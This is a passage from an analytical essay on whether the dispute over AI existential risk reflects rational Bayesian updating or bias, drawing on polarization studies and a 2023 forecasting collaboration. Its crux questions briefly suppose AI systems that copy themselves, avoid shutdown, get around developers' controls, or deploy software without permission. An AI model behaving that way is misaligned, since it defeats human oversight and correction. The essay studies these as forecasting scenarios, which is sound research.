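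It is unclear whether knowledge of machine learning lowers estimates of AI risk. Kestin and Soares suggest that it could raise or lower them. Researchers may worry more because they appreciate the technical difficulties, or less because they think the problems are tractable or because of their choice of career. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, both signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Three people are too few to establish a trend, but their disagreement is not due to any of them lacking knowledge of machine learning.

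Surveying people who know both subjects well would be the most informative. If the camps differ because each knows things the other doesn't, these people's estimates should be closer together than those of specialists in either subject. If their estimates are just as far apart, and each person agrees with their own colleagues, a difference in knowledge probably doesn't explain the split.

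## Whether Bayesian explanations of polarization can be tested

If people who know both AI safety and machine learning still disagree, a Bayesian can suggest that they started with different priors, trust different sources or hold different auxiliary beliefs. But if we choose two people's priors, likelihoods and auxiliary beliefs after seeing how their opinions changed, we can describe almost any pair of changes as rational, and the description explains very little.

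### How little Bayes' rule forbids

In *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, Shmaya and Yariv (2016) consider an experimenter who knows what people would believe after each possible message, but not how people think the messages come about. They proved that, for a yes-or-no claim, any set of posteriors is consistent with Bayes' rule whenever the prior lies strictly between the lowest and the highest of them.

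Suppose Dana is 60% confident that a policy works. A favourable report would raise her confidence to 70%, and an unfavourable one would lower it to 40%. This is consistent with Bayes' rule if she thought a favourable report twice as probable as an unfavourable one, since 2/3 × 70% + 1/3 × 40% = 60%. The opposite reaction, falling to 40% after a favourable report and rising to 70% after an unfavourable one, is also consistent if she thinks favourable reports are more than twice as common when the policy fails than when it works, perhaps because its backers issue them to hide failures. Bayes' rule excludes only a pattern in which both reports move her the same way, such as to 65% and 70%.

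Even that pattern is possible for Bayesians if they may have seen something the experimenter doesn't know about. Molavi (2021), in *Tests of Bayesian Rationality*, gives an example in which everyone starts out 50% confident in a claim, then a quarter of them rise to 80% and the rest become certain. They could all be Bayesians who had assigned a 44% probability to receiving another signal that would have disproved the claim. None of them receives it, because they were wrong about how the signals are generated. In the simplest cases, the only change that is still inconsistent with Bayes' rule is a rise from a credence of exactly zero.

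Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2025), in *Inertial Updating with General Information*, prove a similar result for statements such as "80% of similar patients improved". Few readers have any idea how probable such a statement would be if the treatment didn't work, so a modeller can choose whatever probability fits.

Psychologists have argued about the same problem in Bayesian models of the mind generally. Jones and Love criticized these models in 2011, and Bowers and Davis (2012) challenged the idea that evolution has made our brains close to optimal learners. Critics complain that modellers tell just-so stories by choosing priors and likelihoods to fit results they already have. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) replied by defending explanations by purpose, which biologists also use to show why natural selection might favour one mechanism over another.

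Another reply is that people can test only the specific models they build with a framework, not the framework as a whole. This is fair, but it means that a Bayesian model has to make predictions that could turn out to be wrong. A model whose network rules out polarization meets this requirement, for example, because a single well-measured case would refute it, but a model that someone adjusts until it polarizes does not.

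### When it is right to protect a belief

Auxiliary beliefs are the most convenient place to make such adjustments, since people can blame them whenever evidence goes against a belief they care about. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, shows that this can be correct reasoning. In the 19th century, the planet Uranus did not move as Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Astronomers could give up the theory, or they could give up the auxiliary belief that no undiscovered planet was pulling on Uranus. Let h be the theory, a the auxiliary belief and d the irregular orbit. If d is impossible when h and a are both true, and certain otherwise, then

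P(h | d) = P(h) × (1 − P(a | h)) / (1 − P(a | h) × P(h))

The table applies this to three astronomers who consider h and a independent:

| Theory before | No extra planet, before | Theory after | No extra planet, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 83% | 16% |
| 90% | 95% | 31% | 66% |
| 90% | 50% | 82% | 9% |

The first astronomer was almost sure there was no extra planet but now expects to find one. The second was equally sure there was no extra planet but less sure of the theory, and so mostly blames the theory. In 1845 Le Verrier and Adams worked out that an unseen planet could explain Uranus's orbit, and a year later observers found Neptune.

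The calculation assumes that an extra planet would make the irregular orbit certain. If the planet would make this particular irregularity only 10% probable, while the failure of Newton's theory would still make it certain, the first astronomer's confidence in the theory should drop to 33% instead of 83%. An excuse too vague to predict the specific irregularity therefore protects a belief much less than a precise one.

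People also have to accept what follows from the excuse. If a thorough search had shown that there was no extra planet, the theory's probability in this example would have fallen to zero. Its defenders could have added that the planet was too dark to see, but each added excuse makes the whole defence less probable. If a defence needs three independent excuses, each with a probability of 30%, the chance that all three are true is under 3%. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain a peculiarity in Mercury's orbit, and died convinced that it existed. Einstein's theory eventually explained the orbit without it.

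Protecting a belief stops being correct when someone explains away contrary evidence without lowering their credence in the auxiliary belief that the explanation contradicts, or drops the explanation as soon as it becomes inconvenient. For example, a reader who rejects an unwelcome study because of its method should also place less trust in welcome studies that use it.

### Why motivated reasoning is just as flexible

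The usual alternative to a Bayesian explanation is motivated reasoning, in which people believe what they want to. Mandelbaum, for example, argues that belief change looks less like Bayesian updating than like the work of a "psychological immune system". But Lilley and Wheaton (2024) point out that motivated reasoning is hard to demonstrate, because we first need to know how much people should have changed their beliefs.

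Suppose Eve is 60% confident in a claim that she would like to be true. She reads a study whose result, taken at face value, is three times as probable if the claim is false. That should take her to 33%, but she only falls to 50%. We could write her update as

new log-odds = old log-odds + log of the likelihood ratio + pull of the wish

If she took the study at face value, her wish must have doubled her odds. If the wish had no effect, she must have thought the study was weaker evidence than it looked, with a likelihood ratio of 2/3 instead of 1/3. We see only the total change in her odds, so we can't tell which explanation is right. Comparing her with people on the other side doesn't help much, because they differ from her in both their wishes and their background beliefs. Studies of political identity have the same problem.

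The motivated account also excludes little by itself. If Eve had fallen all the way to 33%, we could say she wanted to be accurate, and if she had fallen further, we could say she was bracing for disappointment. Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, observes that most theories of motivated reasoning exist only in words and offers a computational model instead. Evidence can contradict a precise model of motives, just as it can contradict a Bayesian model with fixed priors.

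### Predicting updates from beliefs measured beforehand

The most direct remedy is to measure people's priors and auxiliary beliefs before they see the evidence, and then predict which way their beliefs will move. *A belief systems analysis of fraud beliefs following the 2020 US election* (Botvinik-Nezer, Jones and Wager, 2023) does this for a belief that many people consider a clear case of wishful thinking. In a survey on 4 November 2020, while six key states were still counting votes, 1,642 Americans reported whom they wanted to win and how strongly, who they thought would win the true vote, and how likely they thought fraud was to affect the result. Each then saw a map with either Biden or Trump as the winner, chosen at random, and answered the fraud question again.

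According to Dartmouth's *Debunking False Beliefs Requires Tackling Belief Systems* (2023), people became more inclined to believe in fraud when their candidate lost and less when he won. The effect was larger among people with stronger preferences. About a third of the sample attributed a hypothetical loss almost entirely to fraud.

The Bayesian model uses people's earlier beliefs about the true winner, the amount of fraud and who would benefit from it, but not whom they wanted to win. A simplified version shows how these beliefs can produce the partisan pattern. Suppose three voters each think there is a 30% chance of fraud, and that any fraud would decide the election:

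| Own candidate won the true vote | Fraud would help the other side | Fraud, after a loss | Fraud, after a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 66% | 5% |
| 80% | 50% | 52% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% | 30% | 30% |

The first voter finds a loss hard to explain without fraud, and the third learns nothing about fraud from either result. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues found that their model predicted the partisan difference accurately and did better than both models of motivated updating and Bayesian models that left out some of the three beliefs.

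This is much stronger evidence than a model fitted after the fact, because the beliefs came first and the researchers chose the outcomes at random. But they could not assign the beliefs at random. A voter may be 80% sure that their candidate won the true vote because they want that to be true, and this wishful thinking would then affect their view of fraud even if they followed Bayes' rule. The study therefore supports a rational account of how people updated on the night, but not of how they formed their priors. The results on the maps were also hypothetical, and people might respond differently to a real defeat.

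Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by changing the auxiliary belief themselves. In an experiment that Gershman describes, participants searched for gold in two mines. Some knew that a tycoon sometimes replaced what was in the mine with gold, and others knew that a bandit sometimes replaced it with rocks. Because the tycoon might have left the gold, rocks were stronger evidence about the mine than gold was, and participants in that group learned more from rocks. Those who knew about the bandit learned more from gold. Participants were too optimistic overall, but changing the auxiliary belief shifted their learning as Bayes' rule predicts.

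Other studies have compared the size of people's updates with what Bayes' rule prescribes. Hill (2017), in *Learning Together Slowly*, measured every input to Bayes' rule as people learned about political facts, and described the participants as "cautious Bayesians". *Bayesian or biased?* finds that people who think more analytically end up closer to an unbiased Bayesian benchmark on political questions.

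Cautious updating may be rational if people don't fully trust what an experimenter tells them. In *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, Noor and Yang (2026) argue that anyone who gives this explanation should also accept its other implications. Suppose a relative asks for money two thirds of the time when in need and one third of the time otherwise, and an acquaintance does so 0.02% and 0.01% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 2 in both cases, so if you fully trust the message, a request from either should raise your probability that the sender is in need from 50% to 67%. If there is a 1% chance that the message is a scam, the relative's request still raises it to 66%, but the acquaintance's leaves it at about 50%. Distrustful Bayesians should therefore discount rare messages most. The main non-Bayesian rules that Noor and Yang compare with theirs don't predict this difference.

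### Changing what people want

Researchers can also keep the information fixed and change what people hope to find. Coutts randomly attached $80 prizes to some outcomes so that participants would want those outcomes, and paid separately for accurate answers. A Bayesian's credence in an outcome should not depend on the prize. Barron ran a similar test with purely financial stakes in *Belief Updating* and found no tendency to give good news more weight than bad. The average participant was close to Bayesian.

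The possible tax rise in Gelpí and colleagues' second study served the same purpose, and it made no overall difference. In an exploratory analysis, people who felt more affected by the issue moved slightly towards the answer that would cost them money, which is the opposite of wishful thinking. But people may care much more about their politics than about a modest sum, so these results do not rule out motivated reasoning on political questions.

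Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, tested this without assigning participants new wishes. Participants give their median estimate of a political fact, such as a crime figure, meaning that they think the true figure is equally likely to be higher or lower. A source then tells them it is higher or lower, and they judge whether the source is truthful. By their own estimate, a truthful source and one that always says the opposite of the truth are each as likely to say "higher" as "lower", so a Bayesian would learn nothing about the source from its message. Thaler still found evidence of politically motivated reasoning on immigration, crime, climate change, gun laws and several other subjects.

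This is the best evidence here that wishes affect judgement, because differences in prior beliefs should cancel out. But they cancel out only if people report their true medians. Someone who believes crime has risen by 20% but reports 10% to sound moderate would have good reason to trust a source that says "higher".

Paying people for accuracy can show whether they mean what they say. Suppose two parties' supporters differ by 40 percentage points when they aren't paid for accuracy and by 15 when they are. The other 25 points probably didn't reflect firm beliefs. But payment may also make people read the evidence more carefully, as it would a Bayesian with limited attention. To separate these effects, researchers could tell some people about the payment before they see the evidence and others afterwards. If the gap also shrinks in the second group, some people's unpaid answers weren't their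 considered views.

### Predictable changes, order and new data

The martingale property offers another test, but it applies to people's own expectations of how their beliefs will change. Molavi's example shows that a whole population can move in one direction without violating it, if people were wrong about the source. In a laboratory, researchers can prevent this error by explaining the source and producing the signals in front of participants. If a report is right 70% of the time, people who start at 50% should end at 70% or 30%, and average 50%. If those who want the claim to be true average 56% instead, they are not following Bayes' rule.

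To test these explanations outside the laboratory, researchers would have to ask people what they expect to believe later and compare the answers with their current beliefs. Dorst's theory allows for foreseeable changes in belief when evidence is ambiguous, so it will be as hard to refute as the models it replaces unless researchers measure ambiguity separately.

The order of the evidence should not affect a Bayesian's final beliefs. Because rational and motivated learning often look alike, Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, use order effects to look for motives. Their first study randomly varies which party endorses a ballot proposition and when participants learn of the endorsement. If knowing the endorsement first changes how people take in the other information, their final beliefs may depend on the order. Such an effect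 would count against exact Bayesian updating, but it would not prove that a motive was responsible, since people who remember their interpretations of evidence but forget the evidence itself are also sensitive to order.

Finally, researchers can compare how well rival models predict answers that weren't used to build them. A model flexible enough to give each of ten possible answers a 10% chance is never badly wrong, but it does worse than a model that gives a 60% chance to the answer a new participant actually chooses. The second model gives that answer six times the probability, so after three such successes the evidence favors it by 216 to 1.

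A test can favor a model other than the usual rivals. In Gelpí and colleagues' second study, a model of a reasoner who considers only two hypotheses outperformed both the ideal Bayesian model and every model of motivated reasoning.

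## Rational models against bias and identity in the AI risk dispute

To test whether people reason well about AI risk, it helps to know in advance what they think each piece of evidence would show. The most direct attempt to find out is an adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023, in which people who disagreed worked together to locate the source of their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, and a journal version came out in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

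The study had 22 participants. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the probability of extinction by AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament and explained their reasoning well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the organizers expected them to give a probability above 10%. The two groups argued on an online forum for eight weeks, and each person had a video call with an opponent every two weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study, while the median concerned participant spent 31.

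At the start and the end, everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Median, start | Median, end | Mean, start | Mean, end | Range, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

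The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, but in log-odds it shrank only from 5.8 to 5.3.

### The case for bias and identity

Someone who doubts the rational models could explain this result more simply. Engineers who earn a living by building AI have a reason to think it is safe, and researchers whose grants depend on the danger have a reason to think it is real. Technology firms may even benefit from alarm. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial in *Nature* which argued that the image of an all-powerful AI helps them because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". The article replies that leading scientists such as Stuart Russell share the concern, and that the journal dismissed it without comparable expertise. That is a fair reply about the danger itself, but it doesn't explain why particular people believe in it.

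The argument is probably strongest when it appeals to community. According to *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, the funder Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority after informal discussions with researchers and investors who had already raised the alarm. Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders, wrote that no mainstream field had the relevant expertise, and that he knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about the question than the philosopher Nick Bostrom or staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Open Philanthropy also paid for the adversarial collaboration, its staff recommended concerned participants, and the sceptics' preparatory reading included Karnofsky's essays. In a community this close, someone who stops believing in the danger could lose a job, friends and a sense of purpose at once.

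Sceptics have standing to protect too. A superforecaster's reputation depends partly on not falling for dramatic stories, so a high estimate might be embarrassing.

Personality could also influence which side people take. The Forecasting Research Institute noticed that the sceptics spent longer on each question, met deadlines more often and answered more emails, which suggests they were more conscientious. Some early readers of the study guessed that the concerned participants were more open to new experiences. Fear might also make a vivid disaster seem more probable, while people who can't bear to think about it might dismiss it.

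### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What we should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Different priors | Shared evidence moves both camps the same way, and about equally far in log-odds |
| Different auxiliary beliefs | The camps disagree about what an event would show, and settling the background question brings them closer |
| Ambiguous evidence | Each camp is better at finding flaws in the other's arguments, and exchanging those flaws narrows the gap |
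| Different reading | The gap closes once both camps know the same material |
| Trust based on agreement | People discount the other camp's conclusions, but not data they can check |
| Linked beliefs | A few basic questions account for most of the gap |
| Money and career | Estimates follow people's interests, and people with no stake fall in between |
| Community and status | Private answers differ from public ones, and people follow their peers even when they already know the peers' reasons |
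| Personality | The camps differ in the same direction on unrelated risks |
| Fear or wishful thinking | Estimates depend on how much an outcome would matter to the person |

Almost all of these explanations are compatible with two groups who argue for eight weeks and barely change their views, so the main result is little help in choosing between them. The groups' medians moved slightly closer together, so the result isn't belief polarization either.

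### Understanding without agreement

After the project, participants listed the best arguments on each side. The concerned group described the sceptics' case largely as the sceptics did: many things would have to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, and the arguments for danger are mostly theoretical. The sceptics described the concerned group's case about as well. This is good evidence against the suggestion, common after the 2022 tournament, that superforecasters had never encountered the arguments.

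Rosenberg and colleagues call this evidence "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. Moderate seems right, because people can summarize an argument without absorbing the years of reading behind it, and some participants still felt that the other side misunderstood them. But arguments can move people who are new to them. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the Harvard newcomers rose by 12 points in a little over an hour. The 2023 participants probably kept their views because they had already taken most of the arguments into account.

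Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to GPT-4, which had just come out. Another had learned more about how often species died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, leaving aside one who corrected a typing error. People who only wanted to stay loyal to the concerned camp would have had little reason to lower their estimates, so the concerned group's changes are evidence against the community explanation, though only mild evidence, because someone who goes from 25% to 20% is still clearly in the camp.

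Money is a poor general explanation for the split. Nine of the sceptics were generalist forecasters with no obvious stake in AI, and they were at the bottom of the range rather than in the middle. In Field's survey, people in industry were only slightly more likely than academics to think catastrophic risks are overstated. Money may still explain the beliefs of some safety researchers or engineers.

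### What would change their minds

The participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them events that might happen by 2030. For the best ones, each person estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The best shared crux was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. Two participants, under the pseudonyms Blake and Yael, show how it works:

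| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
| Catastrophe, current estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Catastrophe, if testers find them | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Catastrophe, if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% |

Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two forecasts into a 22% probability that testers will find the abilities. They therefore expect the answer to narrow the gap by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The gap narrows only in the more likely case, in which testers find nothing and Yael worries less. If testers find the abilities, it grows to 30 points.

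Yael shouldn't expect the gap to shrink, because by the martingale property she should expect her later estimate to equal her present one on average, and Blake's hardly changes either way. Blake thinks the discovery is less likely than Yael does, so he should expect her estimate to fall by almost two points. The 5% is a compromise between these two expectations.

The martingale property also limits how far any crux can be expected to move someone's estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that their estimate will rise to 1% or above. Perfect Bayesians who started this far apart would also expect most single events to leave them far apart, so the weakness of the cruxes is not a sign of stubbornness.

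The same forecasts can show whether the camps would draw opposite conclusions from an event. For each event, the next table gives the odds of catastrophe if the event happens divided by the odds if it does not, based on each group's median answers. A ratio above 1 means that the event would make catastrophe more likely by that group's estimates.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
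| Testers find the abilities described above | 1.1 | 10 |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI after it seeks power | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| An AI writes and deploys better AI-writing software without permission | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Careful thinkers mostly accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 0.07 | 1.0 |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 0.13 | 1.0 |
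| The median superforecaster puts extinction by AI at 5% or more | 1.9 | 50 |

The first four events would worry both groups. This favours different priors over auxiliary beliefs that reverse the meaning of the evidence. It does so only moderately, because the answers are unstable. When people spent ten minutes on the first question instead of an hour, the ratios were 1.8 and 1.7. On another question, about AI killing growing numbers of people in two incidents, the concerned group's median answer was bad news after ten minutes' thought and good news after an hour's. The concerned participants also predicted that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, but shortly afterwards some of them lowered their estimates because of political attention to AI.

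Participants did disagree about whether one piece of evidence, growth of more than 15% in the world economy in some year before 2070, would make a catastrophe more or less likely. Ten thought it would make one more likely, because it would mean that AI had become very powerful. Eight thought it would make one less likely, because it would suggest that people could control such an AI, and four saw no effect. Growth like this could polarize people, just as the repaired faults did. But the concerned group itself split six to five on the question, so this disagreement can't explain the gap between the groups.

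### Whose change of mind counts

Apart from the question about growth, which has a later deadline, each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6% if three of the five alignment researchers halved their estimates, and would be 32% if they didn't. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not change their estimates at all. If superforecasters became worried, the median sceptic's estimate would rise to 1%.

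This is some evidence that trust depends on agreement. However, the comparison isn't quite fair to the sceptics. They already think the alignment researchers' estimates are much too high, so a reduction would tell them little. The concerned group did respond to superforecasters, with a median of 28% if the superforecasters became worried and 17% if they did not. Measuring distrust properly would require asking each group how it would respond if either kind of expert became more worried or less worried.

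The answers to this question also don't show whether peers matter because of trust or community. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks participants would be more likely to treat a peer's change of mind as a sign of new evidence than to want to fit in. That seems plausible, since a forecaster imagining 2030 isn't under much pressure from colleagues today. But someone who habitually follows the group would give the same answer.

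### Disagreement about when

The groups were much closer on a broader question, about the chance that AI would at some point cause extinction, halve the human population or severely reduce well-being:

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

Both groups also expected AI to outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive tasks by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the concerned and 90% for the sceptics. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely.

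This supports the idea that linked beliefs, especially about the pace of change, explain much of the gap, but they do not explain all of it. The median concerned participant put the probability of AI killing more than 60% of humanity before 2100 at 32%, while the median sceptic put it at 1%.

The pattern of answers does not fit well with explanations based on a gloomy or cheerful temperament. The sceptics gave a 4% probability to a large fall in well-being by 2100 through human misuse of AI, higher than the concerned group's 2%. But they gave a 0.02% probability to AI deliberately causing extinction, compared with the concerned group's 12%. General pessimism should raise both estimates. However, in the 2022 tournament the experts gave higher estimates than the superforecasters for every extinction risk, including nuclear war and disease, although the difference was largest for AI. These two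 groups therefore probably differ in some general way, whether in temperament, in method or in who chooses to study catastrophes.

Wishful thinking fits the sceptics' timing rather well, because a disaster after 2200 is easier to accept than one in our children's lifetime. But to explain why the two camps disagree, we would also have to assume that the wish affects only one side's judgement, since concerned people presumably want to survive as much as sceptics do.

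Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the rest of the disagreement to broader views of the world. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that long theoretical arguments usually turn out to be wrong. Concerned participants started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. One of them, under the pseudonym Teshi, observed that both sides distrust long chains of events, but sceptics think extinction requires such a chain and concerned participants think survival does. If four independent events, each with an even chance, are all needed for extinction, its probability is about 6%, but if they are all needed for survival, the probability of extinction is about 94%.

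A Bayesian can treat such starting points as priors, but the dispute then shifts to where those priors came from, which may be training, temperament or friends. Rosenberg and colleagues say they don't know why people's starting points differ.

### Evidence since 2023

By mid-2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's shorter-term questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall, and much more accurate than educated members of the public. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. For example, superforecasters had expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts had expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

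If fear or funding had inflated the experts' view of AI, we would expect them to have overestimated its progress. They underestimated it, which is modest evidence against that explanation. The superforecasters made a larger error on the Olympiad, as we would expect from people who assume that change is slow. We can't infer from either result who is right about 2100, since someone can forecast the next three years well and still be biased about the end of the century.

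In more recent forecasts, experts and superforecasters have moved in the same direction. In the eighth wave of its expert panel, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how much AI will have changed society by 2040. The scale runs up to 10, with electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between the groups. The superforecasters' median date for artificial general intelligence, if it arrives this century, is now 2047, three years earlier than the experts'.

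People defending a sceptical identity would probably have resisted such a revision, so it is moderate evidence that identity isn't the main reason for superforecasters' doubts about AI. But the revision concerns AI's importance, not its danger. About 70% of the superforecasters expect AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 58% of the experts. Superforecasters could come to agree completely about how powerful AI will be and still think it much less likely to kill us. The experts are also a much broader group than the concerned camp.

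The AI incidents of 2026 could provide a sharper test, but LeCun's reaction to the Hugging Face attack isn't enough on its own. His lack of concern could come from a background belief that better design will fix such faults, or from a career spent building AI.

The 2023 participants recorded their interpretations in advance. Their question about disabling a power-seeking AI counted hacking and attempts to get around the developers' controls as power-seeking. Both groups expected such a case to raise the odds of catastrophe. If one of the 2026 incidents meets the question's terms, the Institute could ask the same people for new estimates. A sceptic who called such an event bad news in 2023 but now finds it meaningless would need to point to something new that explains the change, as would a concerned participant whose estimate rose far beyond their earlier forecast.

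### Why agreement among language models settles little

In November 2026 Kauk asked 241 language models the basic AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23 among the AI researchers. The models' closer agreement does not by itself show that salaries, friends and fears, which the models lack, are what divide people on AI risk.

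The conclusion doesn't follow, because the models also lack most of the differences that the rational explanations rely on. They learned from much the same text, which may include the survey question and its published results, and developers then trained them in similar ways. A model could arrive near 10% by averaging what people have written, without reasoning about the danger. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Models released from March 2026 onwards agreed more closely than older ones, and shared data may explain that too. Bayesians with the same prior and evidence should also agree, so both kinds of explanation predict the models' agreement.

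More expensive models gave higher estimates. A typical model gave 7% at the cheap end of the price range and 13% at the expensive end. Letting models reason for longer barely changed their estimates. Kauk suggests checking whether the answers persist when developers leave published estimates out of the training data. An experiment closer to the human dispute would be to train otherwise identical models on what each camp reads and measure how much their estimates differ. Even then, the models would not hold beliefs that they had a reason to protect.

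### The missing study

None of this work varied people's motives or the source of the evidence while keeping the evidence the same. The adversarial collaboration, with only 11 people in each group, was too small to do so reliably. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* offers a partial template for such an experiment. It found that conversations with a language model reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when people thought they were talking to a human, which helps to separate the effect of the evidence from that of the messenger.

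Randomly varying a safety result's author and audience would help separate distrust from a wish to fit in. To test the other explanations too, researchers would need several hundred experts from both camps. Before showing anyone the results, they would record each expert's risk estimate, auxiliary beliefs, sources of income and closest colleagues, and ask what they think particular results would show.

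If the camps differ mainly in their priors, people should change their estimates about as much as they had predicted, regardless of who the author is or who is watching. A follow-up several years later could show whether people who changed jobs also changed their estimates, and if so, which change came first.

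## Whether rational polarization entitles each camp to hold firm

Suppose such a study found that both camps had reasoned well. A concerned researcher might be relieved, because she could keep her estimate without having to call the sceptics fools, and a sceptic might feel the same. The reasoning behind this relief goes roughly as follows:

1. Each camp responded rationally to the evidence and background beliefs it had.
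2. People may keep a credence that they reached rationally.
3. Learning that the other camp was rational too gives them no reason to change it.
4. So each camp may hold firm.

Dorst accepts something close to this conclusion. He believes that guns make people less safe, and he knows that anyone familiar with his biography could have predicted this belief. If predictable beliefs are irrational, so is his, and he thinks nobody can coherently hold a belief they consider irrational. He could claim that only the other side was irrational, but he describes his friends who ended up on that side as smarter than himself. If both sides formed their beliefs rationally, he can keep his and respect theirs. This gives him good reasons to want the argument to work, but those reasons aren't evidence for its premises.

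### Could have been rational, or was

A model in which rational people diverge shows that divergence alone doesn't prove bias, but it doesn't show that any actual group was free of bias. In *Why Rational People Polarize*, Dorst says he can show only that people's polarizing habits could be rational. In *Polarization is Epistemically Innocuous*, Westfall accepts that someone could in principle rationally come to believe in QAnon, the conspiracy theory about a satanic cabal working against Donald Trump. But that person would have needed good grounds for finding the theory plausible and for trusting an anonymous poster, and Westfall sees little reason to think that actual believers had them.

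The AI camps are in a much better position than that, but nobody has established that either of them reached its estimates rationally, so their members should allow for the possibility that they did not. Suppose a researcher puts the risk at 20%. She thinks there is a 70% chance that she weighed the evidence properly, and a 30% chance that her colleagues' alarm inflated her estimate and that careful weighing would have given 4%. She should then lower her estimate to about 15%. A sceptic at 0.12% might likewise think there is a 30% chance that careful weighing would have given 2%. He should then raise his estimate to about 0.7%, nearly six times the original figure.

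### Knowing where the steps lead

A camp might have reasoned well at every step and still have no right to rely on its conclusion. Haley, for example, could expect her word searches to make her almost certain that most of the coins had landed heads, whether or not they had. An outsider who knows her method would learn almost nothing about the coins from her certainty. Since Haley knows the method too, she may have no more right to rely on that certainty than the outsider does.

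Dorst compares polarization to overfishing. Each skipper does best by catching as much as possible, although fish would be more plentiful if everyone caught less. He argues that the remedy is to change the choices people face instead of telling them to be more rational. But the comparison doesn't support holding firm, because a skipper can be right to keep fishing and still be wrong to infer from a full net that the stock is healthy.

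Kelly defended people for examining unwelcome evidence harder but, as Westfall quotes him, thought that people who know about this process should be less confident of the beliefs it has probably favoured. Westfall disagrees, arguing that because our time is limited, we should spend it checking the evidence that is most likely to mislead us. If a friend we know to be kind seems to do something unkind, it makes sense to look for another explanation. Similarly, a student who learns about the causes of crime from professors and never reads racist forums has one-sided information, but reading the forums would make it worse. Westfall thinks noticing this shouldn't make the student less confident, as long as the excluded material really is poor and its authors really are unreliable.

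That seems right about the student, but it gives the AI camps little support. Each camp would be excluding Turing Award winners, and the concerned camp would also be excluding forecasters with excellent records. Westfall recognises that people on the wrong side of a dispute may defend themselves in the same way. He replies that some of them have misjudged their evidence and should change their minds, while the others are doing their best in unfortunate circumstances. This doesn't reassure a camp that can't tell whether it is the unfortunate one.

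### The other camp's credence as evidence

The other camp's rationality presumably gives us some reason to revise our own credence, because a rational person's credence is more informative than a biased person's. If a sceptic arrived at 0.12% by following the evidence, we can infer something about that evidence from the estimate, which we couldn't do if the sceptic would have said 0.12% whatever the evidence was.

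Aumann's theorem makes this exact for people with a common prior. If their evidence is also independent, given whether the catastrophe is coming, they should both end up at

shared odds = (first person's odds × second person's odds) / prior odds

The concerned and sceptical groups in the 2023 adversarial collaboration finished with median estimates of 20% and 0.12%. Two people with those estimates should agree on one of the following figures, depending on where they both started:

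| Common prior | Where both should end up |
|---|---|
| 0.12% | 20% |
| 1% | 2.9% |
| 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 0.12% |

The concerned person and the sceptic can never both hold firm. In the first row the concerned person can, but only because the sceptic has learned nothing, and in the last row the roles are reversed.

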